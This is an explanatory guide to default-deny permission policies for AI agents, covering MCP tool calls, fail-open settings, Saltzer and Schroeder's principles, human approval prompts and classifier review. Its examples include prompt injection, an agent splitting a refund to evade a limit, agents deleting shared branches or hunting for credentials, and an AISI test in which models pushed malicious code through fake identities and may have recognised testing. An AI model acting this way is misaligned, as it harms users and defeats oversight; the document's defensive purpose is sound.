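# Default-deny permission policies for AI agents: writing them, testing them continuously and keeping them narrow

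## What an agent's permission policy is and how it decides

A permission policy for an AI agent is a set of written rules about which actions the agent may carry out. Software outside the language model checks each action the model requests against those rules, then either carries it out or refuses it. Under a default-deny policy, it refuses every action that no rule expressly permits. Operating systems, databases and firewalls controlled people and programs in this way long before language models existed. An agent differs because its model works out the sequence of actions as it runs, partly from text that strangers supply, instead of following one written beforehand.

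### Agents, tools and the protocol between them

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function that the model can request by name, such as a database search, a payment or an email. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern as a model calling tools in a loop on a user's behalf. The user states a task, and the model requests a tool. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then requests the next tool. Each request, made up of a tool's name and its arguments, is a tool call.

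The refund agent, an invented example, answers support emails for an online shop. The shop's systems provide 12 tools, but the agent needs only three, so its policy permits only those. It may use `order_read` to look up an order, `order_refund` to refund amounts under $500, and `email_send` to write to the customer's own address.

Agents usually get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for messages between AI applications and the programs that supply tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes MCP as the industry standard. Anthropic created the protocol and has an interest in describing it that way, but the main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

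Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes how an AI application finds and calls tools. The application (the host) connects to each program that supplies tools (a server) and sends it a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, description and argument schema, and the application passes this list to the model. To use a tool, the application sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. In the overview's example, the application calls `weather_current` to get the weather in San Francisco in imperial units.

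The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent calls tools but doesn't define which calls to allow, so someone still has to write that policy. Its tools specification requires servers to implement access controls and recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. Its architecture page makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies.

### The path of one call

A customer writes that a $38 lamp arrived broken. The refund agent looks up the order, and the model then produces a request for `order_refund` with the order number and the amount. This request is only text in a fixed format, so no money has moved yet. The host turns it into a `tools/call` message and sends it towards the shop's server.

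On the way, the message reaches the enforcement point, where software intercepts a call and applies the decision. For each decision, the enforcement point sends a query to the decision point, the software that evaluates the policy and returns allow or deny. Both terms come from conventional access control, and Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues use them in a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

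In Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the question has four parts: who is acting (the principal), what they want to do (the action), what the action would affect (the resource), and any other facts (the context). Here the principal is the refund agent, the action is `order_refund`, the resource is the lamp order, and the context includes the amount, $38. The decision point evaluates the rules, finds the one that permits refunds under $500, and returns allow with that rule's ID. The enforcement point forwards the call, and the shop's server pays the refund. The model receives the result and drafts a note to the customer, and the `email_send` call then goes through the same steps.

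If the model had requested a $640 refund, no rule would have matched, so the decision point would have returned deny. The enforcement point would then have stopped the message before it reached the server and sent back an error. The model receives that error like any other result and may respond with different calls, such as two refunds of $320. Each is under the limit, and the refund agent's three rules check each call separately, so they would allow both. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the documentation of a product built on this same path, describes rules that take session history into account and can keep a running total under a budget.

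The policy's decision depends as much on the facts it is given as on its rules. The enforcement point can take the amount from the model's arguments, since that is the sum the server will pay. But it has to fetch the customer's own address from the shop's records, because a model that supplied both the recipient and the address to compare it with could always make the check succeed.

It also has to read far enough into the message. Since the July 2026 version of MCP, calls sent over the web carry the tool's name in a header, which lets a gateway authorise a call without opening the message body. A gateway that stops at the tool's name can hold the refund agent to its three tools, but it cannot apply the $500 limit, because the amount is among the arguments. (A server's developers can choose to copy some arguments into headers too.)

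The policy applies whether or not the model cooperates, so a sentence in the agent's instructions such as "never refund $500 or more" is not a policy in this sense. Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent: instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the surrounding program enforces the permission rules. Christodorescu and colleagues argue against relying on the model because, even if it correctly refused unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker could look for the cases in the remaining 1%.

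Attackers' usual method is prompt injection. They plant instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a tool's result, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a compromised flight-search tool that returns a note telling the agent to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker. A decision point applies the same rules to a call whatever text led the model to make it, so it blocks an injected request for a $640 refund but allows one for $450.

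### Permit, forbid and ask

A permit rule allows the calls it matches, and a forbid rule blocks the calls it matches even if a permit rule also matches them. Many products call these "allow" and "deny" rules. In Claude Code, a forbid rule that names a whole tool also hides that tool from the model, while a narrower one leaves the tool visible and blocks only the matching calls. MCP servers can similarly list only the tools that a caller's credentials cover. Hiding the nine unneeded tools from the refund agent would prevent some pointless calls, but the enforcement point should still refuse calls to them, since a model can produce the name of a tool that is not on its list.

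An ask rule holds the call until a person approves or rejects it. When an ask rule and a permit rule match the same call, the ask rule wins in Claude Code, but the permit rule wins in Docker's agent configuration. A team that copies its lists unchanged from Claude Code to Docker can therefore lose a confirmation step.

The default applies to calls that no rule matches. The decision point refuses them under default-deny and allows them under default-allow. Default-deny is built into Cedar, and AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that developers must write a permit rule for anything they want to allow.

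The refund agent's policy could be either default-deny or default-allow. The default-deny version needs three permit rules. The default-allow version needs eleven forbid rules: one against refunds of $500 or more, one against emails to any other address, and one for each of the nine remaining tools. At first, both versions allow and block exactly the same calls. If the shop then adds a thirteenth tool, no rule in either version mentions it, so the default-deny version blocks it and the default-allow version lets the agent use it.

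### When no decision comes back

The default applies only to calls that the decision point has evaluated. If the decision point crashes, times out or loses its network connection, the enforcement point receives no decision and must either refuse the call (failing closed) or let it through (failing open).

This is a separate setting, often in a separate file. Envoy, a widely used proxy that can consult an outside authorisation service before it forwards a request, shows how small it can be. According to Envoy's *External Authorization* page, an option named `failure_mode_allow` determines what happens when that service is unavailable. The option is false unless somebody changes it, and the proxy then refuses the request. Set to true, it lets the request through. The two choices combine freely:

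| Policy and failure setting | A call no rule matches, decision point working | Any call, decision point unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Default-deny, fail-closed | Refused | Refused |
| Default-deny, fail-open | Refused | Carried out |
| Default-allow, fail-closed | Carried out | Refused |
| Default-allow, fail-open | Carried out | Carried out |

The problem in the second row is the easiest to miss. The refund agent, with its three permit rules and a fail-open enforcement point, cannot pay $640 on Monday but can on Tuesday, when the decision point is down. The policy is the same on both days, so a reviewer who reads only the policy will not find the problem.

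Teams choose fail-open for understandable reasons. An operator of Istio, a networking system that uses Envoy, complains in the forum thread *RBAC Fails closed if service related to envoyExtAuthHttp is deleted* that one accidental deletion or mistyped name would block all traffic, and asks for a way to fail open instead. The reply is that access control always fails closed. Failing open is risky because an outsider may be able to cause the failure. Vulners' *CVE-2024-23324* entry describes a flaw, since fixed, that let clients of a fail-open Envoy bypass the authorisation check by making Envoy send it invalid requests.

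Cedar has a related gap, though it still returns a decision. When a rule causes an error during evaluation, for instance because it refers to a field that a record lacks, Cedar skips that rule and decides using the others. An error in a permit rule therefore makes refusal more likely, while an error in a forbid rule makes permission more likely. Suppose the shop adds a rule that forbids refunds on orders flagged for fraud, but some old orders lack the fraud flag field. On those orders, the forbid rule errors, the permit rule for refunds under $500 still matches, and the refund goes through.

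Cedar's designers considered refusing every request for which any rule errors, but decided against it because adding one faulty rule to an application that ran well on 100 might suddenly make it refuse everything. Cedar's response lists the rules that failed, so an enforcement point can refuse the request when any are listed, but only if someone has programmed it to check.

### Three principles from 1975

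Most of these ideas go back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by the MIT researchers Saltzer and Schroeder about computers that many people used at once with different rights. One of its first examples is a human airline reservation agent who may make and cancel bookings but perhaps should not be able to print the passenger list. Its glossary also includes a forerunner of the ask rule, called a "prescript". This is a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which lets a person judge whether the access is necessary.

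The paper lists eight design principles, which its authors offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. Three of them bear directly on tool calls.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion," an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, a tool call is refused if no permit rule matches it. People now call this default-deny, and the original name is unfortunate because it sounds like fail-closed. The later review *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, through which outsiders cannot enter and insiders may leave only in an emergency.

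Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the rights the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. For the refund agent, this applies to the arguments passed to tools as well as the choice of tools, so the policy includes the $500 limit and the restriction on addresses. How far to take it is a matter of judgment. The agent can use `order_read` on any order in the shop, although each email concerns one customer. A stricter policy would let it read only that customer's orders.

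The principle is harder to apply when the agent's job keeps changing. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs only the rights to open that issue and write in its comment box. Nobody could have specified those rights before the request arrived, and the user's next request, to summarise the issue, calls for a different set. The refund agent has one fixed job, so its owner can write its policy in advance.

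Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Zhang and colleagues, who apply the 1975 principles to agents, stress that this includes each later attempt as well as the first. Approval of the $38 refund therefore does not authorize the next one, and a call that reaches the shop's server without passing an enforcement point breaks the principle however good the rules are. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of saving time by remembering earlier decisions, because the authority may have changed in the meantime. If the shop lowers its limit to $200 while approval for a $300 refund is still stored at the decision point, the agent can still issue that refund under the old limit.

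## Deciding whether to refuse by default

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, so a team still has to decide whether refusing by default is worthwhile for its agent. Default-deny takes work to set up and sometimes blocks calls the agent ought to make. The case for it is strong for some agents and weak for others, depending mostly on what their tools can do.

### Listing harms and listing needs

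The main argument for refusing by default is that nobody can list every harmful action in advance, but the actions a task needs are often few enough to list. How true this is depends on the tools. The refund agent's tools have fixed purposes, so eleven forbid rules that someone could write in an afternoon cover everything the shop wants to prevent.

A coding agent usually has a shell, a single tool that runs any command the model types. Many commands can have the same effect, so a list of forbidden commands can miss some of them. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) tested 1,709 such lists from real projects and found that 69% to 98.6% failed to fully block what they were meant to block. Completing a list would take 217 more commands on average.

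Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which agents did things their users hadn't intended, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several of them:

- A user asked for a clean-up of old branches (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies.
- An agent hit an authentication error partway through a task. Instead of asking for permission, it searched configuration files for other credentials that might work.
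- A user wrote "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, without knowing whose it was.
- An agent tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, against a live production database.

Probably nobody would have written a rule against searching for spare credentials before an agent had done it. Default-deny could have stopped some of these actions without that foresight. Most coding tasks don't involve deleting shared branches or altering a production database, so nobody would have had a reason to permit either.

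Refusing by default works only if the permit rules are narrow. A rule that permits every command in the version-control program also permits deleting shared branches. Most policies would have allowed the job deletion, because the user had asked the agent to cancel a job. Only a rule that checked the job's owner would have blocked it.

A list of permitted actions can therefore also fail if one entry permits far more than its author intended. When Claude Code's auto mode starts, it disables users' permit rules for unrestricted shell access and similar rules, and a second model reviews the riskier calls. Anthropic has to list the dangerous rules to do this, and concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete."

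### Tools that arrive later

Under default-deny, the agent could not use the shop's thirteenth tool when it first appeared. This matters more with MCP than with software that ships as one piece, because the host gets the current list of tools from each server. Another company may run the server, and its developers can add a tool without the agent's owner changing anything.

The protection covers new tools but not new features of tools that are already allowed. Suppose the developers of `email_send` add an optional CC field. The refund agent's rule checks only the main recipient, so it allows an email addressed to the customer even if the model has put someone else's address in the new field. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a policy language in which any argument that a rule leaves out is unconstrained. In such a language, the rule's author has to restrict the new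 field explicitly.

A rule that permits "every tool on this server" removes all the protection of refusing by default. Such rules are tempting when a server has forty tools and the agent needs thirty of them.

### Which mistakes get noticed

Saltzer and Schroeder argued for refusing by default because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a system lists what is permitted, a mistake tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a system that lists what is forbidden tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

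Suppose an engineer forgets one rule in the refund agent's policy. If the policy denies by default, the missing rule might be the one that allows `email_send`. Customers would stop getting replies, and the support team would hear about it the same day. If the policy allows by default, the missing rule might be the one that forbids one of the nine tools the agent doesn't need. The mistake would have no effect until the agent used that tool, and perhaps no one would notice even then.

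This argument applies to forgotten rules but not to rules with the wrong content. If the engineer types $5,000 instead of $500 in the permit rule for refunds, the default-deny policy allows a $640 refund, and the customer who receives the money has no reason to complain.

The argument is also weaker for agents, because a person who is wrongly refused usually complains, while an agent may just try something else. In Claude Code's auto mode, a refusal goes back to the agent, which usually finds another path. The program stops to involve the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Sapien, a research system from Google, also returns refusals to the agent without involving the user. This saves interruptions, but a wrong refusal can then go unnoticed for weeks while making the agent's work slightly worse. To get the benefit Saltzer and Schroeder described, a team has to read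 its refusal logs.

### How far to rely on the model

Even a well-trained model might take a harmful action if the policy allows it. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do so. It may be overeager, understanding the user's goal but going further than the user would approve, as in the search for credentials. It may make an honest mistake, such as assuming that a shared resource is a test copy. A prompt injection may redirect it. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said when it published the list that it was not seeing this in practice. Better training may make all four rarer, but a policy can block a call without anyone having to work out which of them caused it.

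Training is unlikely to remove prompt injection completely, because agents have to act on some of the text they read. Tool documentation, for example, is meant to change an agent's behaviour. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarising one GitLab issue, finds that it depends on another, and sensibly summarises both. An injected instruction differs from such legitimate text in its source and in how far it changes the task, but current agents cannot reliably tell where an instruction came from.

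Models also differ in how much restraint they show. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found this out by accident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. A human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

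Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts them in nine of that model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and five other models took none in a combined 44 runs. These rates are rough because the runs weren't independent, as some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online. Still, a team that had tested its agent on one of the five models that took none of these actions would have learned little about how Mythos 5 would behave with the same permissions.

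Newer models did better. AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved, or the newer models may have recognised that they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, their good test results are weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

Asking the model beforehand doesn't settle the matter either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Results were similar but less pronounced in models from other companies.

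The incident is poor evidence of how often an ordinary agent will misbehave. AISI had opened internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable within its intended scope. The public doesn't get models in this configuration, and AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

It is better evidence about defaults. The agents used a connection that AISI had given them so that they could download tools, and none broke out of its sandbox, the isolated machine in which it ran. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes the problem as a capability broader than the agent's intended authority. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also took three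 days to notice the behaviour, which began on 25 July and came to light on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers.

AISI now treats internet access as something to be "actively justified rather than a default". In a later post (2026), AISI says test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The Australian government's guidance for similar tests, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

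Refusing by default would still have required carefully written rules. Much of the activity took place on GitHub, which is also an obvious place to download tools. A rule that permitted all of GitHub would have allowed much of that activity, so the rule would have had to permit downloads and refuse posts.

### What default-deny costs

Someone has to write the rules and keep them current. Anthropic calls sandboxing, its most restrictive option for Claude Code, safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed, hand-written policies soon become inadequate for agents that change their plans as they learn new facts. Default-allow can also impose a heavy burden, but later and less predictably. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident, and AISI's *Building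 a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) did not announce the return of most evaluation work until the start of October, about two months later.

Wrong refusals also add up over a long task. If a check wrongly refuses a share *p* of legitimate calls, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal in *n* calls is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Anthropic measured *p* at 0.4% for auto mode's reviewing model on its employees' real calls. At that rate, a task of 200 calls has a 55% chance of at least one wrong refusal. The tool would be close to useless for long jobs if each wrong refusal ended the session, but most require only one extra call if the agent can try another way.

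Open-ended tasks are the hardest case. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant with a tool called `send_money`. The assistant should use the tool when the user asks it to refund whoever sent money last week, but using it when the user has only asked for a summary of the inbox would be theft. A fixed policy written beforehand must either permit the tool and leave the inbox task open to theft, or forbid it and prevent the refund.

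This is a good objection to fixed policies, but a default-deny policy doesn't have to be fixed. Sapien writes a new one for every task. Before the agent starts, a separate language model turns the user's request and the tool documentation into rules, without seeing any emails or web pages that could contain an injection. For the refund request, the rules let the agent list transactions first, and then send money only to a sender and in an amount from last week's list. The program refuses everything else.

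Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Toolathlon. With four models, the number of tasks agents completed under its policies was within a few percent of the number they completed without restrictions. To measure security, the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy would let any version of the attack through. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, whose tasks are longer. On Toolathlon, a plain list of permitted tools ruled out only about half as many attacks as Sapien's policies did.

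In benchmarks, a default-deny policy that checks only tool names leaves much of the danger in place on long tasks, while a tighter one needn't block much work. In practice, though, a vague request produces a wide policy. The approach also depends on a language model translating the request into rules correctly, with no person checking them.

The last drawback is that some users switch the checks off. Zhang and colleagues warn that people tend to avoid or disable security that is too burdensome. Claude Code has a setting that skips every permission prompt, and Anthropic built auto mode largely for people who use that setting. Others keep the prompts but approve 93% of them, which is a separate problem, or add blanket permit rules for convenience. A strict policy that users soon disable may protect less than a looser one they leave on.

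How much this matters depends on who can switch the policy off. A programmer can change the settings on her own laptop. The refund agent's policy runs on the shop's gateway, where neither the agent nor the customers can change it. The shop's engineers could disable it, but they have little reason to, since it has only three rules and rarely gets in their way.

### A procedure for choosing

The choice is easier if the team makes it separately for each group of actions instead of once for the whole agent. Three questions are enough for most cases.

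1. **Can the team undo the action?** Claude Code's auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without review, partly because version control keeps the earlier copies, and it sends most actions with a wider reach for review. Default-allow is reasonable where the worst result is something the team can restore or throw away. Payments, messages and deletions without a backup call for default-deny. So does sending data out, because nobody can recall a leaked password.
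2. **Can someone list the needed actions before the request arrives?** If so, fixed permit rules will do. If not, the team needs rules written for each task, or a person or reviewing model to decide the calls that no rule covers. An unpredictable task makes default-deny more expensive, but it doesn't make an irreversible action any safer.
3. **Can strangers write text that the agent reads?** If they can, the team should judge each permit rule by the most harmful call it matches, since an injection may produce exactly that call. If they can't, overeagerness and honest mistakes remain, so a "no" here isn't enough to justify default-allow for irreversible actions.

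Applied to three deployments, the questions give these answers:

| Deployment | Can the team undo it? | Needs known in advance? | Text from strangers? | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Mostly not | Yes | Yes, in every email | Deny |
| Coding agent in a disposable sandbox | Yes, inside the sandbox | No | Often | Allow inside, deny at the boundary |
| Coding agent with production credentials | Often not | Only in part | Often | Deny |

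Default-deny has almost no drawbacks for the refund agent, which has one fixed job and three permit rules, but the shop still has to consider the third question. The most harmful refund its policy permits is just under $500, and any customer who writes a persuasive email might get one, possibly more than once. The shop has to decide whether it can bear that loss or should lower the limit.

The coding agent in a disposable sandbox works on a copy of the code, on a machine that the team deletes afterwards. Default-allow makes sense inside the sandbox, because listing the shell commands the agent may need would take a long time and protect very little. The team should still refuse network access by default, permit downloads only from the few sites the work requires, and keep real credentials out of the sandbox. AISI's agents also ran in isolated machines, but the open connection let them act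 on things that deleting a machine could not restore. The team should also review the finished code before merging it, because an injection that can't affect outside systems through the network may still do so through the code.

The decision is hardest for a coding agent with production credentials, because it can do lasting damage, as the attempted database migration in Anthropic's log suggests, and its work is too varied to list completely. Most programming doesn't need production access, so before writing any rules, the team can move most of the agent's work into a sandbox like the one above. The team can then permit the few remaining production operations by name, such as deploying a reviewed version or reading an error log, and send anything else to a person.

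Anthropic advises against using its auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The Australian guidance recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. It covers only test environments, but both measures also suit production because they limit how much an agent can do with a credential and for how long. If the team can't yet name the production operations the agent needs, it can withhold the credentials and have an engineer run those steps, noting each one as a candidate for a permit rule.

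## Handling the calls that no rule settles

Even if a team carefully lists the operations its agent needs, the agent will eventually request something that no rule covers. A strict default-deny policy refuses the call. Many products also offer two less strict options, an ask rule that leaves the decision to a person or a second model that decides in the person's place.

The refund agent runs into this when a customer reports that a $640 order arrived broken, because the refund is over the agent's limit. The shop could refuse the call, ask someone on the support team to approve or reject it, or have another language model judge whether the refund is justified. Only refusal has a result the shop knows in advance, because it blocks every refund of that size, justified or not. The results of the other two options depend on how well the person or model can tell good calls from bad ones.

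### How people answer permission prompts

A common way to handle these calls is to ask a person. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined. They argue that human judgement is indispensable because a request rarely spells out everything the user wants, and no model can supply what the user left out. They add that an attacker who can manipulate the agent's model may be able to manipulate a reviewing model in the same way. But they concede that people become "OK-button machines" when they face dozens of prompts.

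Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured whether people approve dangerous commands in permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text had changed.

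Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode's reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. These included 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share stopped to just 89.6% and still let 110 commands through.

Testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is known as approval fatigue, in which people who answer many requests stop reading them. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer prompts would have helped, but not enough to make these testers good reviewers.

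Anthropic makes the product and published the study in the announcement that auto mode would become the default, so it had a stake in the result. The testers were working on a stranger's exercise and had little to lose, so they may have read less carefully than people whose own databases were at risk. The experiment also doesn't show how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. As the programmer Simon Willison noted, auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

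Evidence from real use points the same way, though less clearly. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which proves little by itself because most of the commands are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they can say no when they understand a proposal. Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the users.

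Engineers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, so the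 exact percentages matter less than the mismatch between how they review code and how they approve actions.

Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without checking them. A diff shows the changed lines of a file beside the old ones, whereas a permission prompt usually shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, traced a contribution from user review in 105 of them.

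In 31 of those reports, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the more general point that the facts needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, a prompt that shows the support team only an order number and "$640" omits whether the same customer got a refund last week.

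### How a second model decides

Auto mode is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Calls that rules and built-in exceptions don't already allow go to the classifier, which works in two stages. In the first, the model answers a single yes-or-no question, with instructions to block when in doubt. The second stage runs only if the answer is "block", and the model then gets the same input again and reasons before it decides.

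Anthropic tested both stages in early 2026 on 10,000 real calls by its employees' agents, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrong refusals about twentyfold, but the full system misses more than twice as many overeager actions as the first stage alone. The 17% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 52 actions, of which about nine were missed. The true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

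In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, an agent asked to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) might force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. The force-push is related to the request, but the user hasn't authorised it.

The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad call, and removes tool results because they may contain injected instructions. As a result, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

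Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test, in which auto mode let through most out-of-scope actions when requests were deliberately vague about what the agent could touch.

A later experiment helps explain why. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of vague tasks on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three products' reviewing models approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a restriction that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool output. For instance, a user might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying that it should delete only the user's own files.

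The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and resubmitted the same actions. Misses fell to between 8% and 26%, and the reviewing models also blocked fewer legitimate calls. When the agents received the sentence and repeated the tasks from the beginning, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions rarely are. The tests also included no attackers trying to fool the reviewing model.

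Switching to a stronger reviewing model didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model declined to answer any of the 197 requests that reached its second stage. Claude Code fails closed when its classifier returns no verdict, so it blocked those calls. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, wrong refusals rose from 23 to 134.

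These results support one claim by Wang and colleagues, that a reviewing model can't enforce a limit nobody has stated. But a person can state the limit before the agent starts, which may work better than asking the same person to apply it at every prompt while the agent is running.

### When people write the rules themselves

People don't necessarily state firm limits when they get the chance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

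One group approved or rejected every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Their group blocked overreach 20.1 percentage points less often than the group that was asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under their rules, and the other 15 ran automatically because of an "allow" rule.

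The four categories were broad, which may explain some of the reluctance to commit. "Never spend money" would have prevented the airport ride that the user had requested. But breadth can't explain the choices about private data, where 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" even though every action in the simulated day was overreach and "never" would have blocked only overreach. They couldn't know what the agent would request, so keeping the decision open may have seemed sensible. But some later approved actions that they had said the agent should never take.

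A design that combines a model with a person can let overreaching actions through, as the second group's results show. The model referred all seven to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

Yan's participants still did much better than Anthropic's testers. Those who judged every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, perhaps because they saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the prompts should have been refused. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command in a long series of ordinary ones, which is closer to what a reviewer faces at work. Yan's experiment was a simulation, with no real money or data at stake. Because its three groups differed in several ways at once, it can't show why the rule-writers approved more.

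An ask rule stops a dangerous call only if the reviewer refuses it. If reviewers approve 86% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, the rule stops only 14% of them. A policy that sends every unmatched call to such reviewers is close to default-allow in practice, even if it is written as default-deny. Before relying on an ask rule, a team should measure how often its own reviewers refuse calls they ought to refuse. It can do this as the research vendor did, by occasionally showing them a fake dangerous request that can't run.

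### Matching the treatment to the call

**Refusal** suits calls that the agent's job doesn't require. The refund agent has no use for nine of the shop's 12 tools, so requests for those nine can be refused without review. Refusal also suits rare, irreversible actions that a person can carry out instead. For example, the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode is supposed never to approve sending code or secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

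The shop can also refuse the agent's call for the $640 refund and put the case in the support team's queue, where an employee opens the order, reads its history and issues the refund. This takes longer than clicking "approve", which is the easiest response to an approval request, but the employee has to look at the order.

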